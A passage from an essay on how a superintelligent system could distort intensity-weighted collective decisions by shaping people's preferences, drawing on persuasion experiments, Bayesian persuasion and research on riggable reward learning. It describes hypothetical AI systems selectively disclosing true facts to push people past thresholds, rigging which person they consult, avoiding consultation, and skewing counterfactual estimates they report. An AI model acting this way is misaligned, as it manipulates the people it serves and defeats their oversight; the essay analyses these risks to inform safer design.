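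Moderation can favor one side in a weighted count. If balanced advice lowered everyone's intensity by half a point, the supporters would have 60 × 1.5 = 90 points and the opponents 40 × 3.5 = 140. The gap would grow from 40 to 50 because the larger group would lose more points in total.

### Persuading people to give money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much AI could change both what people think and what they give. In their donation experiment, 2,888 people each had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, most of them had a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group talked about something unrelated.

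People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more each. Of all the results in these experiments, the larger gifts come closest to showing that AI can make people who already favour something favour it more strongly.

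The extra money may not mean that people cared more. A donation from a £1 windfall is a small sacrifice, and people may give it more freely than their own savings. The researchers also told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Someone who gives more after learning this may care about children exactly as much as before, but think that a donation does more good. Similarly, if a supporter in the valley offered more money for the reservoir after a conversation, the system might have changed what she valued or only what she believed about dams. An intensity-weighted count would treat both changes alike.

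Hackenburg and colleagues also ran three experiments on attitudes to British policies. AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. Of the people who originally opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

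If AI could convert the reservoir's supporters at close to this rate, it could easily win over the eleven needed to reverse the result of a head count. Giving everyone an equal vote would therefore only partly protect the decision from the system's influence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In comparisons between groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

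### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policies, and 2,782 rated their attitudes a second time. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had taken part made a new decision, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

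One conversation therefore has a large but brief effect, so its importance depends on when the residents vote. A system that persuaded supporters the evening before the vote would get nearly the full effect, and the reservoir would remain after their feelings had returned to normal. If the vote were a year later, most of the effect would probably have gone, unless the system had kept talking to them.

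Much less is known about the effects of talking to the same system repeatedly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies of 3,075 people, including a three-week experiment. It found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. That suggests regular use can affect things people care about deeply, but the researchers didn't measure how strongly people preferred one option to another.

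### What the results can tell us about a superintelligence

In these experiments, existing models changed how strongly people care, to some extent, in conversations lasting a few minutes. How much more a superintelligence could do is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none did better than the average for AI. So persuasion in general isn't limited to what the best humans can achieve.

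If an AI's advantage in persuasion comes from giving people more information, greater intelligence may not increase it indefinitely, because current systems already write faster than people can read. A superintelligence would have to gain any further advantage in other ways, such as choosing better arguments for each person or knowing when to raise them. Experiments in which AI wins mainly through volume are weak evidence of how much those choices could add.

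The size of the effects outside experiments is also uncertain. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies had agreed to take part, and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation about policies. The debaters had chosen policies they expected to argue for persuasively, so opinions were probably easier to change than on an average issue. Residents might ignore an AI that tried to talk to them about their valley, or have firm views about their own homes. But a system that people consulted every day would have far more than 14 minutes, and could persuade them gradually.

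### Why telling the truth isn't enough

Requiring the system to tell the truth would rule out false warnings, but an honest persuader can still influence people a great deal by choosing what they find out. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who never lies.

The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, regardless of guilt. He faces a judge who convicts whenever a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor presents no evidence, the judge never convicts. If the prosecutor orders a perfect test, the judge convicts the guilty 30%.

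He can do better by ordering a less accurate test. Suppose the test always gives a positive result for guilty defendants and also gives one for a share x of innocent defendants. He reports every result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the test works. After a positive result, she works out the probability of guilt by dividing the guilty defendants who test positive by everyone who does:

P(guilty | positive) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x)

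The prosecutor wants the largest x that keeps this probability at 0.5 or above. That requires 0.7x ≤ 0.3, so he chooses x = 3/7. The test is then positive for 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that half the people she convicts are innocent.

No other test would get him more convictions. The judge's estimates of guilt must average 0.3 across all defendants, because that is the true proportion who are guilty and she updates correctly on each result. If she convicts a share q of defendants, and her estimate for each of them is at least 0.5, those cases contribute at least 0.5q to the average. So 0.5q can't exceed 0.3, and q can't exceed 0.6.

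The reservoir decision has a similar threshold. Suppose the supporters' intensity depends on how likely they think their wells are to fail. It would be 1 if they knew the wells were safe and about 4.3 if they knew the wells would fail. They currently think failure is 30% likely, so their intensity is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4.3, or about 2. The opponents' intensity is 4 whatever happens to the wells. Flooding wins when the supporters' intensity is more than 2.67, which happens when they think failure is more than 50% likely.

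Suppose there are 100 valleys like this one, and the wells will fail in 30 of them. If the system told everyone the full truth, residents would flood those 30 valleys and save the rest. Instead, it could commission a survey that reports danger in all 30 and in 30 of the 70 valleys with safe wells. Supporters who hear that their valley is in danger correctly conclude that failure is 50% likely. If the survey were very slightly more accurate, their estimate would be just above 50%, and residents would flood nearly 60 of the 100 valleys. They would have saved almost half of those valleys if they had known all the facts.

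Everyone's beliefs in this example are reasonable. Supporters in the 60 valleys with a warning care with an intensity of 2.67, and those in the other 40, who know their wells are safe, care with an intensity of 1. The average across all the valleys is still 2, so someone checking only the average would find no change, even though the survey doubled the number of dams. The system gains because the decision depends on whether intensity passes a threshold, and the survey takes supporters just past that threshold as often as possible.

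### Choosing facts for each side

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must choose a test before he knows the result and then report that result. A superintelligence might already know the facts and choose which to mention. If residents understood how it chose, they could allow for this. A supporter who knew that the system reported only bad news about wells would learn little from more bad news, and would become suspicious when it had none to report.

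People don't always allow for a system's selection of facts. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, even though one-sided facts were the main reason these chatbots made their attitudes more extreme. Suppose that water levels are falling in 80% of wells in a valley where the supply will fail, and in 50% of wells where it is safe. The system tells a supporter, who starts with a 30% estimate of failure, about two wells with falling levels, and she assumes it picked them at random. Each report multiplies the odds of failure by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds rise from 3:7 to about 1.1:1. She now thinks failure is 52% likely, which is high enough for her to favor flooding the valley. But even if the supply is safe, half the wells have falling levels, so the system can easily find two true examples.

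*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a similar problem, in which an AI gives someone examples that fit their hypothesis rather than examples that reflect how the world works. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers. Among the 105 people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect is small, and confidence about a number puzzle isn't the same as how strongly someone cares, but it shows that people can become surer without the chatbot having to lie. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model, in which even an ideally rational person can grow more and more confident in a mistaken idea by talking to a sycophantic AI.

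The system could also show supporters and opponents different facts. Suppose the wells are running low, but a pipeline could supply the town. Suppose also that flooding the valley would destroy a graveyard, but displaced families would get new houses nearby. News about the wells raises a supporter's intensity by half a point, and news about the pipeline lowers it by half a point. News about the graveyard raises an opponent's intensity by half a point, and news about the houses lowers it by half a point. If everyone hears all four facts, supporters stay at 2, opponents stay at 4, and the valley is saved.

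If the system tells supporters only about the wells and opponents only about the houses, flooding wins by 60 × 2.5 = 150 points to 40 × 3.5 = 140. If it tells supporters only about the pipeline and opponents only about the graveyard, saving the valley wins by 180 points to 90. Neighbours who compared what they had heard might notice the difference, but someone who checked each message for accuracy would find no errors. The system couldn't avoid choosing which facts to share, because a real reservoir would involve thousands of relevant facts and residents would have time to hear only a few.

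## Setting the weights by earlier, uninfluenced or idealised preferences

If a system can't consult people without affecting how strongly they care, its designers might set the weights by a reference point instead of by how strongly people care now. A reference point is a standard that the system's present influence isn't supposed to move, such as how strongly people cared last year, or how strongly they would have cared if the system had never existed. The designers would also need a rule for deciding which influence to cancel, because they wouldn't want to cancel the effect of true reports along with that of false ones.

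Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that such a rule can't come from society's own values. Designers must make three decisions, which he calls standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Someone can bias all three while designing the system, by giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions, or gerrymandering the groups whose votes the system adds up. Once the system is running, they could change who has standing by killing their rivals, or change what the system measures by forcibly assimilating them. Making supporters care more strongly also changes what it measures. Baum calls all of this manipulation, but he uses the word broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he thinks people should encourage.

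In Baum's main illustration, someone kills everybody who disagrees with their ethical views. A system that follows the values of everyone alive would then adopt the killer's views, and the survivors might see nothing wrong with that. So the designers need a rule against such influence. Baum argues that they can't derive this rule from society's values, because it helps determine what those values are.

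The same circle can arise without violence. Suppose one rule lets the system campaign freely about the reservoir, and another allows it only to answer residents' questions. After a year of campaigning, residents might be grateful for what the system had taught them and vote to keep the first rule. If they had spent that year under the second rule instead, they might be glad that nobody had tried to sway them and vote to keep that one. Each rule would win a vote among the people who had lived under it, so the designers couldn't use those votes to choose between them.

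### Letting an earlier vote decide

The residents could instead vote on the rule before anyone switches the system on. The system couldn't have influenced that vote, so the residents wouldn't be using preferences it gave them to judge whether it should produce such preferences.

Baum leaves some room for this. He suggests that we may judge influence by whether an existing social choice process supports it, whether it improves the choice of standing, measurement or aggregation, or whether some other kind of ethical theory approves of it. Killing opponents is wrong by the first criterion wherever a society has collectively outlawed killing. In a dictatorship whose laws nobody voted for, it might be wrong only by an outside ethical theory. Baum says little about how to apply the first criterion beyond consulting the local laws. But laws against murder are much clearer than any law about whether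 a system may mention drought before it mentions a graveyard.

An earlier vote also needs rules, such as whether to count everyone's vote equally or give more weight to people who care more. If residents already know about the reservoir, the sixty supporters might back free campaigning because they expect it to help them, and win 60 to 40. It would be better to hold the vote before anyone knows which disputes the rule will affect.

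Baum is therefore right that some starting decision has to come from outside the process, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds, because every democracy began with arrangements that no vote under its own rules had approved. For the weights, the important question is whether the system influenced the starting decision, and an earlier vote can prevent that influence.

Whether residents can amend the rule is a harder question. If they can never change it, they must live with the judgement of people who had no experience of a superintelligence. If they can change it, the system can influence their votes. Requiring the agreement of, say, 80 of the 100 residents would make it harder for the system to bring about a change this way, but it would also make a bad rule harder to correct.

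### Eight objectives for people who change

An earlier vote could also choose the reference point from the options in Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight objectives for a system whose actions can change the person it serves. In the table, θ is the person's state of mind, rₜ(θ) is the score that someone in that state gives to step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
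|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), with each step scored by the person as they are at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H), with every step scored by the person as they are at the end | Ignores everything they objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀), with every step scored by the person as they were at the start | Can trap people in old preferences |
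| Natural shifts reward | Σ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × rₜ(θ), added up over every θ as well | Can still push people into lives they come to dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would under inaction | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step alone | Allows influence that works immediately |
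| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ′), with every step scored by one chosen state of mind, θ′ | Someone must choose θ′ |
| ParetoUD | No single total; Σ rₜ(θ) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | May permit only inaction |

The real-time and myopic objectives use present feelings, so they offer no outside standard. The final objective is worse, because a system that followed it could flood the valley, reconcile everyone to the loss, and count their later contentment as approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people judge replies after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced their judgement.

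The other five correspond to the reference points that a designer might try.

### Recording intensities before the system acts

The simplest reference point is an old record, such as a survey taken before the system started. If that survey recorded an intensity of 2 for supporters and 4 for opponents, keeping the valley dry wins by 160 to 120, whatever the system later tells anyone. Anyone can also check the record, which isn't true of most other reference points.

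But people sometimes have good reason to change. If supporters learn that their wells will fail, and their intensity rises to 4.3, the record still puts them at 2. Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem, lock-in, in which a system actively keeps someone's preferences from changing. Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system records his preferences. If he later comes to his senses by chance, a system that scores by the record has reason to turn him back into a believer. Similarly, if a construction company had been advertising the reservoir during the survey, the system would treat the effect of the advertisements as residents' settled view.

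Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case in a cooking game. A player at first cares only about serving finished soups, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. Putting an onion in a pot would help the team, but it would also make the player keener on onions and so less devoted to serving soups. A robot partner that scores outcomes by the player's initial preferences therefore has reason to block them from putting the onion in. Recording people's preferences again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because someone whose preferences the system had preserved would report the same ones.

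An old record can also give a system an indirect reason to change people, as with the farmers' children who would rather have moved to the city. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would come to hate being a poet. If the assistant is scored by his original ambition, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score each further step at −10. The objective doesn't limit how unhappy he might become.

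### Estimating intensities without the system

A counterfactual baseline uses the preferences people would have had without the system's influence, so it allows for changes that have other causes. Suppose a newspaper would have investigated the wells anyway, and its report would have raised supporters' intensity to 3. Their total would then be 180, so the valley should be flooded. If the newspaper had only a 50% chance of publishing, the natural shifts objective would weight each supporter at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Their total would be 150, so the valley would stay dry.

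Taken literally, the formula would keep the weight at 2.5 even after the newspaper published. A designer could correct this by updating the probabilities as events unfold, but the system would then have to distinguish events it helped cause from those that would have happened anyway.

This baseline doesn't help Derek, because he would go on wanting to be a poet if left alone, and the system would still push him into it. The natural shifts objective also leaves out helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is the purpose of a good teacher or therapist.

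Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter version, the constrained real-time objective. It forbids any policy that makes preferences develop differently than they would have if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy this allows. In the valley, the system couldn't tell people the truth about their wells if this would change how they felt. It might not even be allowed to build a dam that all 100 residents wanted, because living beside a reservoir would change how they felt about reservoirs.

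### Asking what better-informed people would want

Another approach is to set the weights by how strongly people would care if they knew the relevant facts. This is one form of the privileged objective. Carroll and colleagues give the example of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence follow what humankind would want under better conditions.

This reference point works well when people disagree about a single fact. Suppose again that supporters would care with a strength of 1 if they knew their wells were safe and 4.3 if they knew the wells would fail. The system would find out which is true and set the supporters' total at 60 if the wells are safe or 258 if they will fail, against the opponents' 160. It would gain nothing by telling supporters selected facts, because their actual beliefs wouldn't affect the count.

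Most idealised preferences are harder to find. Carroll and colleagues see two approaches, but doubt that either would work. One is to infer people's real wishes from their imperfect answers. A supporter who answers 4 may care at level 4 and judge the danger correctly, or care at level 2 and overestimate the danger, and we can't tell which from her answer alone. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can learn both people's biases and their values from their behaviour without further assumptions.

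The other route is to put people in a position to answer well, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Richard Brandt added that such a judge would be vividly imaginative, impartial and calm. Picturing a drowned village vividly would probably make the reservoir's opponents care more, while calmness would probably make them care less. Impartiality could remove the differences that weighting was meant to capture. A farmer who cared no more about his own house than about anyone else's might agree with everyone else about the reservoir, leaving no minority with stronger feelings to protect.

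So someone still has to decide what counts as better conditions, and small differences in those conditions could change the result. Even if they chose well, the system might have reason to make people less like their idealised selves. If a fully informed Derek wanted to be a poet, the system would still push him into a life that made him stop wanting to be one.

### Requiring every version of a person to agree

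The last of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, avoids choosing among versions of a person. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would score it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could be in. The system must choose an unambiguously desirable policy that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

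Bob's two selves want opposite things, so only inaction passes in his case. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, the objective leads the system to do nothing or to continue its default behaviour.

In the fifth, a man drinks one unit of water a day but aims for two. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of him thinks two units are better than one, so the policy passes. But he scored his situation at −1 before the system intervened, and once anxious he scores the new one at −5. Carroll and colleagues aren't sure whether this influence is acceptable. The requirement compares results from one point of view at a time, so it doesn't stop a system from moving someone to a point of view from which everything looks worse.

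If inaction leaves the valley dry, the requirement would give each opponent a veto, because some version of that person would object to flooding. A designer could instead apply it to the weighted count, and allow flooding only if it wins under all the intensities the system could bring about. Suppose the system can move anyone's intensity by one point. In the least favourable case for flooding, supporters fall to 1 and opponents rise to 5, so flooding loses by 200 to 60. If supporters started at 9 and opponents at 2, flooding would pass even in the least favourable case, by 480 to 120.

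This weaker requirement protects decisions that are clear enough, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the system becomes more persuasive. A superintelligence that could reduce anyone's intensity to 0 could never flood the valley if anyone opposed it, because it could always make supporters stop caring. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for a related reason. Inaction always passes, so they think ParetoUD would often recommend only inaction, and that designers need a further account of which changes in preferences are good.

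### Learning that the system can't steer

These objectives specify whose preferences count, but a system must also learn what those preferences are. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while acting on it. In its running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 points if the child wants to be a banker but only 1 if the child wants to be a doctor, because banking is the easier goal.

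Suppose that the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable. It is unriggable if, on average, the child's actions make no difference to the goal they learn. To calculate this average, let a history be everything the child does and observes:

expected goal = Σ P(history given the child's policy) × average goal learned from that history

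Learning is unriggable if this expected goal is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far.

Uninfluenceable learning satisfies a stronger condition, that facts about the world fix the goal and the child's actions only provide evidence about those facts. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same answer, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, then asking either one gives a 50% chance of each goal, so the learning is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which parent the child asks.

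An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse that goal. The chance that its goal will be a win for white stays at 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by reversing its goal and losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Checking averages has the same weakness. In the valley, a slanted survey could double the number of dams while leaving average intensity unchanged.

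A riggable learner may even accept a loss that is bad for every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 point whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that whenever a learning process is riggable, some relabelling of its goals makes the best policy a certain loss by the standard of every goal.

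A system could easily rig a consultation of the valley's residents. If asking what they would pay to save the valley favours flooding it, and asking what compensation they would accept for losing it favours saving it, the system can determine the result by choosing which question to ask.

### The counterfactual method

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain it with the example of a goal in an envelope. If a system must pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If it must pursue the goal that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must pursue the goal that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing a new one.

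In general, the designer specifies a default policy. For each way the world might be, the system works out what goal it would have learned under that policy, and adopts that goal. Its real actions can help it discover which world it is in, but can't change the goal that goes with that world.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot in a small grid, training it 1,000 times in each set-up. The robot could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move lost 0.1 points, and the father stood nearer than the mother. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the counterfactual robot treated her answer as correct. The table shows the best policy each robot learned and its average score by the mother's answer.

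| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer: 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |
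| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer: 5.2 | Does the same: 5.2 |

In the second set-up, the ordinary robot predicted that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asked, its goal still gave equal weight to "banker" and "doctor". Under that goal, the money was worth 4.9 points after subtracting the cost of moving, so the robot avoided asking. A system that expected residents to choose the option that was harder for it to carry out could have a similar reason not to consult them.

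The experiments show that the counterfactual method removes these incentives, but not that it finds the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother was right. If the default policy had been to ask the father, the same method would have followed his answer instead. In the valley, the designers would have to choose the default consultation, including its wording and the options it offers.

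Making a learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with letting people correct it. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" someone. If residents later told the system that its baseline no longer represented them, it would have no reason to give their complaint any weight.

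### Baselines under a ruling superintelligence

Experimenters can sometimes estimate what people would have wanted without an influence by observing a control group that wasn't exposed to it. A superintelligence that governed everyone would leave no such group. People who never spoke to it would still talk to neighbours who had, read news it had affected, and work in an economy it managed. Children born under its rule would have no earlier preferences to record, and some of them would never have been born without it. The system would therefore have to estimate who would have existed as well as how strongly they would have cared.

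Even a baseline from before the system existed would reflect past influence. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples, who tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. Genocide greatly reduced their numbers, which lowered the weight of those values in any count of people alive today. Working out what the population would otherwise have been is difficult, partly because imported diseases might have killed many people even if the colonists had meant no harm.

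It is also unclear what would count as inaction for a governing system. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is hard to apply in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where it is. Suppose the system already runs the pumps that supply the valley's town. If it had never existed, people would be running the pumps themselves, and supporters might care about the reservoir at 2. If it shut down today, the town would lose its water, and supporters might care at 10. Both baselines describe life without the system, but the valley would stay dry under the first and be flooded under the second.

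Old records become less useful as the options change. A survey about flooding the valley doesn't measure how strongly residents would prefer a desalination plant that the system invented ten years later. Someone could try to infer this from what residents said about water bills and the landscape, but the result would be a prediction rather than a record.

The system itself would usually make that prediction, so a system that favoured one outcome could still bias the result by changing its estimates instead of people's feelings. If it estimated supporters' counterfactual intensity at 2.7 instead of 2, the valley would be flooded, and nobody could check the estimate against a world without the system. The counterfactual method assumes that the system follows its instructions and reports its estimates honestly.

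Designers could reduce the risk by fixing the method of estimation before anyone knew which decisions it would affect. They could also require the system to report a range of estimates and act only if the same option wins across the whole range. If the estimates of how strongly supporters would have cared ran from 1.5 to 2.5, their total would be at most 150, and the valley would stay dry. If the range went up to 3, their total could reach 180, and the baseline wouldn't settle the decision. The range would probably widen as the years passed and the world without the system became harder to imagine.

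### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran reject the search for a fixed set of preferences. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should govern how those wants develop. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and broad values. A supporter's fear of drought might belong to the first layer, and her wish to be a good neighbour to the third.

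Their model follows the state of the world and the person's preferences and beliefs over time. The system chooses actions, while designers and institutions control how it presents information and asks questions. In the valley, for example, an elected council could choose the wording of the survey, while the system only answered residents' queries. The system would try to improve people's well-being, as best it could estimate it, within certain constraints on how it changed people.

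One constraint is inner coherence, which limits the total conflict among a person's layers of preference over time. Another is reflective endorsement, which requires that people looking back not regret too much of what happened. Kanwal and Tran also want beliefs to stay grounded in evidence and manipulation to be limited.

This approach avoids lock-in, and it could accept a supporter's growing concern if she had reached it through good information and still endorsed it years later. But a system could satisfy the two constraints by changing what people care about. It could eliminate inner conflict by making a resident care fanatically about the reservoir at every level. It could also pass the test of reflective endorsement by changing the person who does the reflecting, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences people have at the end. The final reward objective has the same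 weakness. The approach would therefore depend mostly on its limits on manipulation, and setting those limits raises Baum's problem of where to find a standard for good and bad influence.

Lock-in can happen even if a system has no motive to cause it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record M of its user's values V, and updates it at a rate λ. The user's values move towards the assistant's record at a rate α, and towards E, the values that best suit current conditions, at a rate w. If we ignore random changes and the influence of other people, the two rules are:

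change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Suppose that conditions keep changing, so that E moves by v at every step. Once M and V are moving at the same speed as E, M must be v/λ behind V. Substituting this into the second rule shows how far the user's values lag behind conditions:

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

If w is 0.1 and the assistant has no influence, the lag equals 10 steps of change in conditions. If α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the lag is 40 steps. If the assistant updates its record faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag falls to 16 steps. So if the climate gets steadily drier, residents who trust assistants that reflect their old opinions will be slower to see the need for a reservoir.

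Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which users keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, although both have lost touch with their circumstances. They conclude that assistants should adapt as values change. Their model assumes that some values suit a society best at any given time, which people in the valley might dispute. They worked out what could follow from a set of assumptions, and didn't measure how people respond to real assistants.

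A designer could also combine reference points. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Suppose the valley's designers gave past and present intensities equal shares, and supporters' recorded past intensity was 2. The supporters' present intensity would then have to rise above 3.33, rather than 2.67, for the valley to be flooded. This would halve the effect of any warning, true or false. Including future selves would be riskier, because the system would have had more time to influence them.

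## Weighing needs instead of felt intensity

Weights taken from an old survey, an estimate of life without the system or an idealised preference all depend on how strongly people care, did care or would care. Designers could instead base the weights on what people need, which is one way to measure their stake in a decision. The farmer on the valley floor would then count for more than the occasional walker, even if the walker felt worse.

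### Scanlon on urgency

In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon (1975) distinguishes two kinds of standard for comparing how a policy affects different people. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and any other standard is objective. Intensity-weighted deference relies on a subjective standard. Scanlon thinks our judgements about whose claims are urgent seem to follow an objective standard, because subjective standards give answers that strike us as badly wrong.

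Scanlon's example, which Cohen (1989) quotes in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care about the monument as much as about food. But Scanlon thinks the man has a weaker claim on strangers for help with the monument than for help getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. He may still have some claim to help with the monument, but its strength depends on how important the interest is by a standard that others can share, which his devotion doesn't settle.

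Such a standard would remove the incentive to make people care more. A supporter of the reservoir would keep the same weight however much the system frightened her, just as she would if intensities were recorded in advance. To change the count, the system would have to change her needs, the list of needs, or which side she is on.

Scanlon was less confident about why the standard should be objective, and called the reasons inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if we called an interest urgent only because we already thought people had a strong claim to it. An objective standard also resists influence, which is a separate reason to use it and holds even if nobody can answer Scanlon's worry.

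### Should people who want more receive more?

If the system has made the supporters long for a reservoir, not getting it will disappoint them more than it would have before. The question of whether this entitles them to more resembles an older one about expensive tastes, which take more resources than usual to satisfy. Knight (2009) gives a simple case. Steve and Harry have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, while Harry gets 10 from a hamburger and 1 from a steak. A steak costs £10 and a hamburger £2, so one good meal takes all of Steve's money and a fifth of Harry's. A policy of making them equally well off would have to give Steve more money.

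In *What Is Equality?*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) rejects policies of this kind, partly because people value enjoyment differently. Two scholars may both care about creative work, but one may be willing to give up far more pleasure for it, so making them equal in enjoyment would leave them unequal in what matters more to them. Dworkin also argues from the case of Louis, who has taught himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin would give Louis nothing extra, because he thinks justice requires equal resources rather than equal satisfaction.

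Cohen agrees about Louis, but only because Louis chose his taste. He contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, but Paul hates fishing and can't help it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography and thinks Dworkin's theory would not. Cohen cares most about whether someone could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. He treats choice as a matter of degree, so the more a person knew when they took up an expensive interest, the less they can complain about its price.

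Scanlon, as Cohen quotes him, thinks a person's claim on others for help in satisfying an interest doesn't depend on whether the interest came from a conscious decision or a series of chance encounters. What matters is that the person might never have had the interest, which suggests that it isn't central to a human life.

These views give different answers when a superintelligence has instilled the taste. Cohen's rule would let the system strengthen the supporters' claim of justice by working on their feelings, since they didn't choose to long for the reservoir, though his rule looks the most humane of the three. Dworkin's rule would generally give the added longing no weight, although he makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have. Scanlon's would give it little weight, since a desire that the system could create is one that people might not have had. The drawback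 of Dworkin's and Scanlon's rules is that residents would have to live with a frustration that someone else gave them.

Cohen's account offers a way to reduce that drawback without flooding the valley. He thinks someone with an unchosen expensive taste who would accept free therapy to lose it should get the therapy. The supporters could similarly get help undoing what the system did to them, or money for their disappointment, while their added intensity was left out of the count. But some would refuse the help because they now sincerely wanted a reservoir. Cohen thinks society might still owe a concert hall to lovers of expensive, difficult music who would turn down such therapy. So his rule would leave some of the system's influence in place.

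### People who have learned to want little

Felt intensity can also understate a person's claim. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of a later book by Dworkin, cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that education generally teaches men to expect more from life than women do, so it takes more resources to satisfy men to the same level. Weighing claims by felt intensity would favour the men because of that education.

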